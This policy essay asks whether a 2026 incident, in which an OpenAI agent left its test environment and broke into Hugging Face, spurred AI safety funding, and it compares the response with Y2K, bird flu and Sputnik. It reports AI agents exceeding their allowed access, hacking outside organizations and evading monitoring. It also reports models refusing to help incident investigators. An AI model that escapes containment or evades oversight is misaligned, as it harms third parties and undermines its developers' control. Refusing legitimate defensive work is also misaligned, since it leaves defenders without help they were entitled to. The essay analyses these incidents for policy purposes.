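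Experts disagreed about whether the agent had gone "rogue", as many headlines put it. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Scientific American that the agent had cheated to do what it was asked to do. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair because OpenAI clearly did not want its models to hack another company to complete a task. Neither thought the agent had developed malicious goals, but their difference in emphasis affects what a government might want to pay for. If the main problem was a badly sealed test, the remedy is mostly better security at AI companies. Research on why models behave this way is also needed if the main problem was that the model ignored limits its developers took for granted.

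Anthropic soon disclosed that its models had also left test environments and gained unauthorized access to outside organizations. By December, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) was describing a six-month series of hacks by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. Johnson writes that Anthropic's models also took part in the Hugging Face break-in, but this is probably a mistake. Scientific American and *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) both attribute the break-in to OpenAI's models alone, and Smalley treats Anthropic's incidents as separate.

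### Was it a focusing event?

The break-in fits Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event better than the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview did, because it was sudden. Although OpenAI had scheduled the test, the break-in itself was unscheduled, so no company or interest group could prepare a campaign around it.

The break-in did little harm, but Birkland's definition of a focusing event includes events that reveal the possibility of greater harm. Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of the security company Abundant Security, told Scientific American that AI companies had run such tests for years, but that the models were now capable enough for a failed test to affect real systems. He expected people to look back on the incident as a turning point in AI safety.

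It is harder to say whether the break-in was rare. In July it was the first incident of its kind to become widely known. By October two senators were writing that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Besides break-ins, that number includes cases in which models bypassed safeguards, evaded monitoring or did something else unexpected. People may pay less attention to incidents when they are frequent, or they may see them as one large event, as they did with COVID-19 cases. Members of Congress seem to see them as one event so far, and by December they were talking about a wave of hacks.

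The break-in least resembles a focusing event in its "community of interest", the identifiable group that an event harms or threatens. Hugging Face and its users are a small group with little political influence. Almost every organization has computers that a model could attack, but that group is too broad to lobby as one. Hobbhahn thought OpenAI was lucky that its agent had hit another AI company instead of ordinary people. That target probably also reduced the political effect. Few legislators would have noticed any consequence of the break-in themselves, whereas the anthrax letters closed congressional offices.

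Policymakers and the public learned of the break-in at nearly the same time, a little after the two companies and the police. News of the intrusion came first, and news of OpenAI's responsibility followed a few days later. The first public account came from the victim, Hugging Face, which made it harder to dismiss as advertising than Anthropic's own description of Mythos.

### The response from July to December

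The table lists the main responses in date order. "Attention" covers hearings, letters, new groups and reported intentions, none of which changes the law or a budget.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| July 23 | House "kill switch" bill | Bill |
| July 29 | Reported Republican effort to restore funding for the cybersecurity agency CISA | Attention |
| August 24 | Attempt to add containment rules to the FRONTIER Act | Bill |
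| September 17 | News conference on the Stop Rogue AI Act | Bill |
| September 21 | AI Cyber Defense Act, with a $100 million pilot program | Bill proposing an authorization |
| October | British promise of £120 million for the AI Security Institute | Money, promised |
| October 4 | President Trump's AI task force | Attention |
| October 13 | Letter from Senators Cantwell and Rounds | Attention |
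| November | Outline of the SAFE AI Act | Bill in preparation |
| November 12 | Senate spending bills for fiscal 2027 | Money, proposed |
| November 19 | House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | Attention |
| December 2 | House Oversight Committee hearing | Attention |

The first bill came a week after Hugging Face's announcement. It would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). This power could matter a great deal, but using it would cost far less than running a research program.

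The earliest sign of funding involved the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect government networks, infrastructure and elections from hackers. Politico reported on July 29 that Republicans in Congress wanted to restore the agency funding and staff they had earlier voted to cut. Raw Story's *GOP rushes to save election security agency gutted by Trump* (2026) summarizes the report and says they changed their position after the OpenAI incident. Two of the Republicans, Andy Ogles and Morgan Luttrell, had previously voted against money for CISA.

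The break-in may well have made that reversal easier, but there were other possible reasons. A national election was three months away, and CISA helps to secure elections. Representative Nick LaLota, another Republican, told Politico that Congress had to invest in the technology and workforce needed to stay ahead of the country's adversaries, an argument about foreign enemies that he could have made before July.

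In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, pushed to add language on containing AI models to the FRONTIER Act, a major AI bill already under discussion. He wanted a committee to take up the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). In Kingdon's terms, the break-in gave an existing proposal a new problem to solve.

The September pilot program had a different cause. According to Starks (2026), in *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*, hackers' attacks on several water facilities in the preceding months inspired Representative Josh Gottheimer's AI Cyber Defense Act. Gottheimer, a Democrat, helps lead his party's commission on AI, and the bill also had Republican sponsors. The bill would give operators of critical infrastructure free access to leading AI models to find and fix flaws in their own systems,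 with priority for small, rural, public and nonprofit operators. Four days before introducing it, Gottheimer had appeared with Mike Lawler, a Republican, to promote the Stop Rogue AI Act.

The bill would authorize $100 million for 2027 to 2031, but appropriators would still have to provide the money. The White House's cyber office had recently announced a similar pilot in Texas that had no significant budget and relied on companies to volunteer their services.

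On October 4, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. Nine days later, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton and the president's science adviser. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they asked the administration to make sure that CAISI had enough money and expertise to keep up with the leading models. They also wanted CAISI, the Energy Department and its national laboratories to be able to test models for serious security risks without depending on the developers.

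The senators called CAISI by a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was at least its third in three years. Their letter was the clearest request for AI safety money prompted by the summer's incidents, but its recipients could only ask Congress for the money or move it from other uses.

The House caucus that began in November has the most direct link to the break-in. When announcing it, Representative George Whitesides, a Democrat and one of its three chairs, said the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents had underscored the need for Congress to understand the risks. Seven of the 26 founding members were Republicans, which Smalley calls notable because the White House opposed regulating AI. The caucus plans to arrange briefings after AI security incidents and to promote bills from both parties. It cannot spend money, but its members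 can press the committees that do.

### Rules for companies instead of government programs

Most of these proposals would regulate AI companies, an important difference from the earlier cases. A government that worries about asteroids has to pay for telescopes because it has no one to regulate. After the break-in, legislators could blame an American company and require it to change its behavior at its own expense.

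The closest parallel is the Exxon Valdez oil spill, after which Congress passed a law on oil spills. A focusing event can therefore change policy substantially without increasing public spending much. Most of the response to the break-in does not appear in budgets.

The House Oversight Committee's hearing on December 2 followed this pattern. Representative Maxwell Frost, a Democrat, said that companies whose models could carry out such breaches also had to secure the systems they ran. A month earlier, two Democrats and a Republican had published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require AI companies to publish and follow safety plans and to disclose how they use AI to do research on its own, with civil penalties for violations.

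Republicans at the hearing were more cautious. Representative Eric Burlison wanted to know where existing laws fell short before considering new ones. He doubted that a regulation that took two or three years to write would still suit the technology when it came into force. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, also urged the government to enforce existing laws. He argued that the incidents resulted from human decisions, since people had designed the test environments, set the objectives and started the runs.

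The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has a gap when it comes to AI agents, because prosecutors must show that somebody intended to get into a computer without permission. Johnson notes that in many of the reported cases, no person had asked the agent to hack anything. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had suggested changing the law to make developers criminally liable for hacks by their agents.

These people disagreed about how much new law was needed, but they all expected the companies to do most of the work. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, told the committee that companies should have to test their most powerful models before release, report serious incidents to federal regulators, and let independent evaluators check their safeguards. The government would still have to pay people to read those reports and understand the test results. If Congress passes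 such rules and leaves CAISI at $10 million a year, it will repeat what it did to NASA in 2005, when it ordered a much larger asteroid survey without funding it.

### What the spending bills provide

CAISI gets its money through the spending bill that covers the Commerce Department, the Justice Department and several science agencies. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) sent its version to the full House on May 15, two months before the break-in, so nothing in that version could be a response.

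CAISI's budget is part of the research account of its parent agency, NIST. NIST's June presentation, *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), gives the totals for that account in millions of dollars. The middle row is the difference between the other two and is mainly money for local projects that legislators requested.

| NIST research account | 2026 (enacted) | 2027 (requested) | 2027 (House bill) |
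|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programs | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Local projects | 405.3 | 0 | 274.6 |
| Total | 1,249.2 | 729.2 | 1,000.0 |

The House bill exceeds the administration's request only because it includes money for local projects, and it would give the laboratories slightly less than the administration wanted. House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary* puts the laboratories' cut from the year before at $119 million, or about 14%.

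A smaller total for NIST doesn't necessarily mean less for CAISI. The administration's request would cut the laboratories by nearly as much while raising CAISI from $10 million to $27 million. The House bill would allow the same increase, but other laboratory programs would have to shrink to pay for it.

The Senate's version is better evidence of the break-in's effect because the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released it on November 12, almost four months afterward. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, the committee's summary of the bill, lists $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole and no separate amount for CAISI. That is about $250 million more than the administration requested, but it isn't a sign that the break-in made legislators more generous. The House bill from May, before the break-in, would give NIST at least $1.175 billion, counting local projects and a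 $175 million program for small manufacturers.

The committee's stated reasons don't point to the break-in either. The opening summary of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* presents AI research at NIST and two other agencies as a way to make the country more competitive, alongside quantum technology and weather research. Supporters of CAISI made much the same case in April, before the break-in.

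If Congress gives CAISI $27 million for 2027, the center's budget will almost triple in the first fiscal year after the break-in. The administration requested that amount three months before the break-in, so only money beyond $27 million would suggest an effect. Even then, the break-in might explain only why an earlier proposal succeeded. Obernolte had proposed $100 million a year in June, and Babin told the committee at the same meeting that he fully supported raising the authorization.

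On July 22, six days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, the government pledged $5 billion for using AI in science (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). This was not a safety program, and officials could hardly have put it together in response to an incident that had just become public. The president's science adviser acknowledged the same day that total federal research funding would fall in 2027.

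Britain's promise of £120 million is the best candidate for new AI safety money. It equals half the four-year sum the government promised the AI Security Institute in 2025. The promise came three months after the break-in, while several companies were disclosing incidents. But before July, the institute already had an established budget and was doing work that ministers valued. Evidence that ministers decided on the increase because of the summer's incidents would support the link much more strongly than the timing does.

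### AI safety or cyberdefense?

AI safety research studies why models do things their developers didn't intend, and how to test, monitor and contain them. Cyberdefense is meant to make computer systems harder to break into, whoever or whatever is attacking. The break-in involved failures in both areas, because OpenAI did not keep its agent inside the test and Hugging Face's systems had weaknesses the agent could use.

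In Congress, most proposals with money attached were for cyberdefense. Restoring CISA's budget would help the government protect networks, and Gottheimer's pilot would help a small town's water company repair its software. The pilot's $100 million over five years averages $20 million a year, the same amount that Obernolte's bill would authorize for CAISI, the government's main AI testing office.

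Cyberdefense is worth funding because secure systems limit the damage an escaped model can do and also keep out criminals and foreign governments. Hugging Face's experience suggests that better access to AI would help defenders. When its staff tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, the models refused because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used a freely available model on its own computers, and it advised others to have one ready. That advice suits a company that distributes such models, but the refusals were a real problem.

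Better defenses at water companies would not have kept OpenAI's agent inside its test environment. Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, was surprised to learn from an OpenAI post that the company had only just begun to monitor an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of judging each step separately. He thought such monitoring should be standard. CISA's budget does not fund the AI safety research needed to do it reliably, or to find out why a model would treat hacking another company as an acceptable way to finish a task.

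Some work falls under both headings. CAISI tests how well models can hack, which is useful to people who defend networks and to people who worry about losing control of AI. In their letter, Cantwell and Rounds also asked for safety standards, testing and AI tools for defense together. This overlap could help CAISI attract money from legislators who care only about security, as biodefense money once supported ordinary disease research. As with biodefense, it is also hard to say how much of the money serves each purpose. If Congress raises CISA's budget and officials describe the increase as a response to dangerous AI, the total for "AI safety" could grow quickly while funding for research on controlling AI models stays the same.

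The Senate committee released its bill for the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, on the same day as the Commerce bill. If the final version increases CISA's funding, the Republican promises of July will have had some effect, though on cyberdefense funding.

### Why five months is too short

Congress could have provided emergency money in the less than five months between Hugging Face's announcement and early December. After the first anthrax case in 2001, it took about three months to increase HHS's biodefense budget tenfold. It could act that quickly partly because the year's spending bills were still unfinished. They were also unfinished in the autumn of 2026, so Congress had a similar opportunity to add money for AI safety.

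The administration can also move quickly when it wants to. On November 12 it asked Congress for $30.1 billion to modernize air traffic control. The next day, aviation authorities had to ground flights nationwide, and by November 17 the request had grown to $50.1 billion. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes the administration's late push for money, mentioning air traffic control and defense but not AI safety. The break-in clearly did not cause the kind of alarm that the anthrax letters did.

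A slower increase is still possible. The comet hit Jupiter in 1994, and NASA did not double its search budget until 1998. The regular budget process has had little chance to respond to the break-in. The administration wrote its 2027 request before July, and the House committee wrote its bill before then too. Only the Senate committee finished its bill afterward, and Congress still has to settle the differences.

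The government is funded by a stopgap law that expires on December 11, 2026. Such laws generally continue the previous year's funding, which for CAISI means up to $10 million. Congress could pass the full-year bills before the law expires, or pass another stopgap and leave the decision to the next Congress. Democrats won the House and Senate in November and will take control in January 2027.

The change of control could help or hurt funding. House Democrats have promised investigations and new rules for AI companies, which gives them a reason to pay for the staff to carry these out. But President Trump can veto their bills. CAISI has had support from both parties, including a unanimous committee vote in June, and could lose some of it if its budget becomes part of a fight over regulation. Any bill introduced since July that hasn't become law when the old Congress ends will have to be reintroduced.

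Smalley reports polling, cited by the new caucus, in which more than half of voters considered AI a major issue and 43% trusted neither party to manage it. That gives both parties a reason to do something visible. The polling is weaker evidence of whether they will fund research, which few voters would see.

The break-in's effect on budgets will also become harder to isolate. Attacks on water systems, disclosures by several AI companies and a national election all came within five months of it. If AI safety budgets rise in 2028, supporters will probably be able to cite newer and more serious incidents.

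The president's budget request for fiscal 2028 is due on February 1, 2027. Agencies prepared much of it in the autumn of 2026, so it will be the first request in which they could consider the break-in from the start. Any money it includes for CAISI would arrive in October 2027 at the earliest, almost fifteen months after the break-in. Birkland's two-year window for judging an event's effect on the political agenda runs until July 2028, and the five-year check on the budget won't be possible until 2031.

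## Must AI safety funding wait for a disaster?

Governments don't have to wait for an AI disaster before funding AI safety. Congress provided $6.1 billion for pandemic flu in 2005 and 2006, when no flu pandemic was under way, and federal agencies spent more than $8.5 billion repairing their computers before the year 2000. But bird flu was already killing people abroad, and agencies knew the day on which unrepaired computers would start to fail, which made both problems urgent. AI safety has no such deadline, and the people who work on it disagree about how much even a disaster would help.

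Whether AI safety funding must wait for a disaster is usually discussed in terms of "warning shots". A warning shot is an AI-caused event that greatly raises concern about catastrophic risk without being the catastrophe itself.

### Do governments act only after disasters?

Many people in AI safety assume that governments will do little until an AI system causes serious harm, perhaps on the scale of Chernobyl or September 11. Some have said they hope for a small disaster soon, which others find callous.

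The history of other risks gives some support to the view that AI safety funding must wait for a disaster. HHS's biodefense budget grew tenfold within about three months of the first anthrax case, and the Exxon Valdez spill ended fourteen years of deadlock over oil-spill law. Many problems compete for officials' attention, and voters don't seem to reward officials for preventing disasters that nobody sees.

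But the rule has exceptions. Britain promised £100 million for AI safety after the release of a chatbot, and NASA first asked for much more money to find asteroids because it wanted somewhere to send astronauts. Bird flu and the Year 2000 repairs are larger exceptions, and they show what can lead governments to spend without a disaster.

### Bird flu in 2005

The H5N1 strain of bird flu killed six people in Hong Kong in 1997. By November 2005 it had spread to other parts of Asia and to Europe, infecting more than 120 people and killing more than 60, according to *Pandemic Influenza* (Lister 2005). It was still mainly a disease of birds, but health officials feared it would start to pass easily between people.

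On November 1, 2005, President Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a flu pandemic and designated the whole amount as an emergency requirement (Bush, 2005). *Bush asks $7.1 billion to prepare for flu pandemic* (CIDRAP News, 2005) reported that, in a speech the same day, he acknowledged there was no flu pandemic anywhere in the world. The largest items were $2.8 billion for faster ways of making vaccines, $1.2 billion for 20 million more doses of H5N1 vaccine and $1 billion for antiviral drugs (*Bush seeks $7.1bn for bird flu fight*, Dawn, 2005).

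Congress provided $3.8 billion that December and another $2.3 billion the following June, or 85% of the request in total. The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007) gives the amounts that went to HHS specifically for pandemic flu, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Regular appropriations | Emergency supplementals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 2005 | 99 | 83 | 182 |
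| 2006 | 63 | 5,620 | 5,683 |
| 2007 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Congress acted before a pandemic, but after other alarming events. In October 2004 a production failure at one factory cut off half of the country's supply of injectable flu vaccine. In August 2005 Hurricane Katrina made people doubt that the government was ready for any kind of disaster, and in the autumn H5N1 reached Europe. Time reported that the Senate had already approved a record sum for flu in September, so legislators were already worried when Bush made his request. The hurricane had nothing to do with flu, but it probably made the request easier to approve. AI safety might similarly benefit from a disaster that AI did not cause, such as a large cyberattack by people.

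The money was mostly temporary. The fall in funding from 2006 to 2007 looks steeper than it was, because the administration had intended the $2.3 billion for 2007. But the regular budget did not grow to replace the emergency money. The administration asked for $352 million in regular funds for 2007, and Congress specified only $100 million. Members then tried to add $625 million through war-spending bills. Bush vetoed the first bill, and Congress took the flu money out of the second. The administration had called its own flu request an emergency in 2005, but it now objected to treating flu preparedness as emergency spending.

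### The Year 2000 repairs

Many older computers stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could not tell 2000 from 1900. Unrepaired systems might miscalculate benefits or stop working. At the first congressional hearing on the problem, in April 1996, the estimated cost of repairing federal systems was $30 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem*.

The White House budget office's own estimate, in February 1997, was much lower, at $2.3 billion. Nextgov's *Year 2000 solutions are fighting time and money* (1997) recounts that Congress's auditor GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, added the problem to its list of the government's most serious management risks that month, and that members of Congress worried agencies were being unrealistic. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999) shows the estimate rising almost every quarter, to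 $8.7 billion by May 1999.

The main agencies' reported costs also rose quickly, from $72 million in fiscal 1996 to $830 million in 1997 and more than $2.7 billion in 1998. In 1998 Congress added $3.35 billion in emergency money, about a third of it for the Defense Department. John Koskinen, who led the federal Y2K effort, put the government's final bill at more than $8.5 billion and the cost to the whole country at $100 billion, according to Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (1999).

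The government acted before anyone died because the problem was unusually clear. Officials could not dispute or postpone the deadline. Programmers knew what would go wrong and how to fix it, and each agency was protecting its own systems. The White House budget office made agencies report their progress every quarter, and several congressional committees held hearings.

AI safety lacks most of these advantages. Experts disagree about when AI might become catastrophically dangerous and what would go wrong, and nobody has a complete method for preventing a catastrophe. The Year 2000 repairs were also temporary, and Senator Bob Bennett disbanded the Senate's special committee in February 2000 because its work was done. Testing AI models will have to continue as long as companies release new ones. The Year 2000 case shows that legislators will fund efforts to prevent a harm they have never seen,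 but it is weaker evidence that they will do so without a deadline.

### Soares's case that a disaster would change little

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, doubts that even a disaster would make governments act sensibly. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, posted as So8res (2022), he treated COVID-19 as a test case for how governments would respond to AI.

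Soares's main test was gain-of-function research, in which scientists change germs to study them, sometimes making them more contagious or deadly. Some people suspect that such research caused the pandemic. Soares thought banning this research should be far easier than restraining AI, because few researchers wanted to do it, governments paid for much of it, and a pandemic had just killed millions. AI companies, by contrast, have enormous profits at stake, and the case for expecting a catastrophe from AI is more abstract. Yet Soares wrote that, by October 2022, efforts to improve policy on biological risks had achieved "approximately nothing".

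That judgment was too harsh, at least about the United States in the long run. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and to suspend it in the United States until a new policy was ready. The order fell well short of a global ban and came five years after the pandemic began. Congress also raised spending on the four main preparedness programs by about 15% after inflation. Both responses were small compared with the harm the pandemic had done.

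Soares's essay drew two good replies from commenters. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, pointed out that COVID-19 is only one example, and that governments can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one. He suggested the Year 2000 computer repairs as a possible success. Another commenter thought that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons had been harder than banning gain-of-function research would be. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and no two governments have a comparable interest in holding back AI.

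The other reply was that it may be better to look to AI companies than to governments. The AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah both hoped mainly that a warning shot would change how AI companies behave. This is plausible, because a company can change its procedures without waiting for a vote. After the Hugging Face break-in, for instance, OpenAI disclosed that it had begun to monitor an agent's whole sequence of actions. But such changes don't give the government its own experts, and the public would still depend on companies to check themselves.

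### The 0.66% estimate

Another commenter, the forecaster Eli Lifland, tried to quantify the value of warning shots. He assumed that AI would lead to catastrophe without any warning shots, and asked how likely one or more of them would be to lead to a good future instead. He broke the question into four steps, each conditional on the success of the earlier ones.

| Step | Estimate in 2022 | Running product | What 2026 has changed |
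|---|---|---|---|
| At least one warning shot happens | 75% | 75% | It has arguably happened |
| People worried about AI have a good plan for responding | 50% | 37.5% | More plans exist, but they are untested |
| They have enough influence to get the plan carried out | 35% | 13.1% | They have more allies in Congress, but no new US money |
| The plan makes the difference between catastrophe and a good future | 5% | 0.66% | Nothing that anyone can measure |

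The full calculation is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.0066, or 0.66%. Lifland wrote it quickly and called the numbers very rough. He also thought 0.66% was fairly high for a single way of making a difference to AI risk.

The 0.66% figure is the chance of averting a catastrophe, not the chance that a warning shot brings more money. The first three steps are more relevant to funding. They give a 13% chance that a warning shot happens and leads someone to carry out a good plan. Lifland had in mind plans that might be "quite drastic". Advocates should need less influence to enlarge a government testing office, which is not drastic.

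The events of 2026 bear most clearly on the first step. If the break-ins by AI models count as a warning shot, that step's probability rises from 75% to 100%, but the total rises only to about 0.88%. Even if the first three steps were certain, the total would be only 5%. Lifland is most pessimistic about the last step, and a year of hearings and bills can't show whether any plan would prevent a catastrophe.

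Thomas Larsen, another commenter, made very different assumptions. He put the chance of a warning shot at less than 10%. If one happened, he thought there was an 80% chance that people would devote many more resources to safety, and a 70% chance that this would be enough. Multiplying these gives a total of less than 5.6%, an upper limit more than eight times Lifland's figure. Larsen expected that after a warning shot, researchers at AI companies would take the danger much more seriously and OpenAI would move most of its resources into safety. A third commenter offered to bet against that.

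Estimates like these are useful mainly for finding where people disagree. Lifland and Larsen disagreed about whether a warning shot would occur, and even more about how much good the response would do.

### Would people recognize a warning shot?

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think a disaster could help, but only if people already understand the risk and know what they want done about it.

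An AI disaster might be confusing. Suppose an AI system that manages intensive-care equipment lets several thousand patients die. The news would come from one hospital at a time, and one might blame a power cut while another blamed a faulty software update. By the time investigators found the real cause, many people would have settled on an explanation or lost interest. Those who accepted the finding might still disagree about what it meant.

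The response to the Hugging Face break-in partly bears this out. In 2022, a commenter on Soares's essay predicted that people would blame an AI incident on one company's leader instead of seeing a general problem with AI. Neil Chilson similarly attributed the summer's incidents to human decisions. He may be partly right, but his argument also makes research on the models themselves seem less urgent.

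A near miss is especially easy to dismiss because some people may conclude from the lack of a disaster that existing safeguards were good enough. Others may conclude from the same event that the danger is real. Whether an event counts as a warning shot therefore depends on how people react to it, much as researchers can recognize a focusing event only by its effects.

Preparation does not guarantee money either. Astronomers had explained the asteroid hazard for years and had a costed plan when the comet hit Jupiter, and NASA still turned them down. Some shocks also need little explanation. Senators did not need to be told why anthrax spores in the mail were dangerous. The argument for preparation is also hard to refute, because if a disaster changes nothing, its supporters can always say the public was not prepared. Explaining the risk beforehand probably helps most with accidents whose cause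 would be in doubt.

### Would officials act to protect themselves?

The most optimistic view is that governments will act without a disaster once officials understand that advanced AI could kill them too. People who hold it think the usual historical comparisons are misleading, because politicians were unlikely to be among the victims of an oil spill or a factory fire and so could wait for one before acting. They might treat AI more like a possible war with a powerful enemy. For example, governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had detonated one.

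Events in September 2026 gave some support to this. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported alarm among members of Congress after insiders at Anthropic warned that AI could end humanity. The alarm was a response to warnings about the future rather than to a disaster or even an accident. A few days later Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, led a bipartisan push for urgent regulation (*'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*, Common Dreams, 2026). In *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow down* (2026), Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who now runs an AI advocacy group, relied on the developers' own warnings to urge Congress to act before it was too late.

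The effect of the warnings alone is hard to judge, because they came less than two months after the Hugging Face break-in and legislators were also worried about cyberattacks. The warnings clearly got attention, but no new money.

Personal danger may also motivate officials less than the optimists think, as it seems to have done during COVID-19. An official who believes AI is a threat may still think the threat is distant, or that a foreign rival's AI is the greater danger.

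The nuclear example supports the same conclusion. A commenter on Soares's essay noted that Western governments did listen when scientists, including Albert Einstein, warned them that an atomic bomb might be possible, and responded by building one as fast as they could.

### Sputnik and what a shock would pay for

A shock can bring a great deal of money without making anyone safer. On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which harmed nobody. Americans had already heard that the Soviets had hydrogen bombs and had tested a long-range missile that August, but a satellite passing overhead made those facts much more frightening.

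Within a year of Sputnik's launch, Congress had created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for teaching in science, mathematics and foreign languages. By 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget was about three times its level before the launch. Most of this spending was meant to help the United States catch up with the Soviet Union. Some of it had lasting benefits, but little went toward reducing the risk of nuclear war.

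An AI shock could have a similar effect, especially if it came from China. A Chinese model with surprising military abilities would give Congress a strong reason to pay for more computing power and faster development at home. In the 2022 discussion, one commenter observed that governments find it easiest to do what they already know how to do, such as spending on computing and imposing sanctions on rivals. Another doubted that this would help, since an uncontrollable American system would be no safer than a Chinese one.

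The American shocks of 2026 led to neither a race on the scale of the one after Sputnik nor money for safety research. The response to a shock probably depends a lot on who gets the blame. Legislators who blame an American company can regulate it, while blaming a foreign rival gives them a reason to spend on competition.

A shock could also produce bad rules, because rules written in a panic might not address its cause. Egan and colleagues worry that a serious AI accident could set the industry back for decades, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did for nuclear power, though people who want AI companies to slow down might welcome that.

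### What governments could do before a shock

Governments could plan their response to a disaster in advance. Egan and colleagues recommend that officials prepare "playbooks" for different AI emergencies, setting out which powers the government has, who can use them and who needs to be told. They also want an interagency group to report regularly to Congress, at first every quarter, on the risks and any new laws needed. Congress can move fast once it agrees on what to do. In March 2020 it negotiated and passed the $2.2 trillion CARES Act in little more than a week.

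Playbooks and draft bills cost almost nothing, but they go out of date. The US government published its National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016 and did not substantially revise it for eight years. A plan for AI could be obsolete much sooner. A draft bill also still has to pass, and many AI bills are already pending in Congress.

Another option is a standing emergency fund that an agency could use as soon as something went wrong. After an AI incident, it might pay for outside experts and computing time while Congress debated a longer response. Congress did something similar in 1998, when it set up $3.35 billion in emergency money for Year 2000 repairs before agencies had settled exactly how to spend it. By May 1999 the White House had allocated about $2.7 billion of it.

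Money set aside in advance is hard to protect because legislators are tempted to use unspent funds to pay for something else. In the spring of 1999, less than a year before the deadline, the Senate passed a spending bill that would have cut the civilian part of the Year 2000 fund, and Koskinen had to ask Congress to leave it alone, according to Route Fifty's *Koskinen* (1999). An AI fund without a deadline would be harder to defend. The government's reserve fund for disease outbreaks has survived, but most of its money came from COVID-19 relief laws.

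*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments avoid heavy regulation of AI for now while spending "an almost unlimited amount" on the ability to regulate it well later. Nobody knows what the most powerful future systems will be able to do, so detailed rules written now might be wrong. But hiring experts and setting up secure ways to test models takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late.

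Under their program, AI companies would have to publish their safety policies and report more sensitive details to the government privately. Employees who reported serious dangers would have legal protection even if their company had broken no law. The government would test more models itself and help companies guard against theft. It would also hire more experts than it currently needs and form a "reserve corps" of private-company employees to call on in an emergency. In the United States, the first step toward better testing would be to establish CAISI in law and give it funding and a wider mandate.

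This is more useful than a draft law or an emergency fund alone, because both need people who can use them. An agency with a few specialists cannot spend $100 million well in a month. Egan and colleagues drew up a budget for CAISI of $59.2 million a year. Of that, $34.2 million would pay for 100 staff, including ten experts on cyberattacks and ten on biology. Another $20 million would go to contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million to computing.

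Expertise can still go unused, as in 2026, when CAISI had experts who could evaluate leading models but stopped publishing its research. Critics of a stronger AI agency fear the opposite, that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals because of the danger of abuse. They argue that being good at testing models does not make a government much more able to threaten its own citizens. This argument is more convincing for testing than for collecting company secrets, which an administration could use against a company it disliked.

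### Might early money be wasted?

When no disaster follows spending on prevention, it is hard to tell whether the spending was necessary. After January 1, 2000 passed without serious trouble, some people concluded that the Y2K computer repairs had worked, and others that the danger had been exaggerated.

Congress mostly took the first view. Representative Stephen Horn, a California Republican who had followed the problem for years, argued that companies had also spent heavily, and that their boards would not have let them waste hundreds of millions of dollars. Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) describes this comparison as his independent proof. The comparison falls short of proof because companies faced the same uncertainty as the government, as well as the risk of lawsuits, and so could have overspent too.

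Skeptics pointed out that countries that had prepared much less also had few visible failures. According to Deseret News, Bennett replied that the press had underreported problems abroad because many people were too embarrassed to talk about them. *Y2K Aftermath: Crisis Averted* (2000), the final report of Bennett's Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, avoids any deep inquiry into whether the money was well spent, as Slate notes. Some of it probably was not. GAO found that agencies had postponed many other computer projects, including work on security, because of the repairs.

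Winter and Bullock accept that early AI safety funding may be wasted. They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would justify its cost many times over, because of the 5% chance that it improves such an important transition. A program with a 5% chance of success breaks even if success is worth twenty times what the program costs. For CAISI's $59.2 million budget, success would have to be worth about $1.2 billion for each year of funding. Preventing one large AI-enabled attack on hospitals or banks could easily be worth that much.

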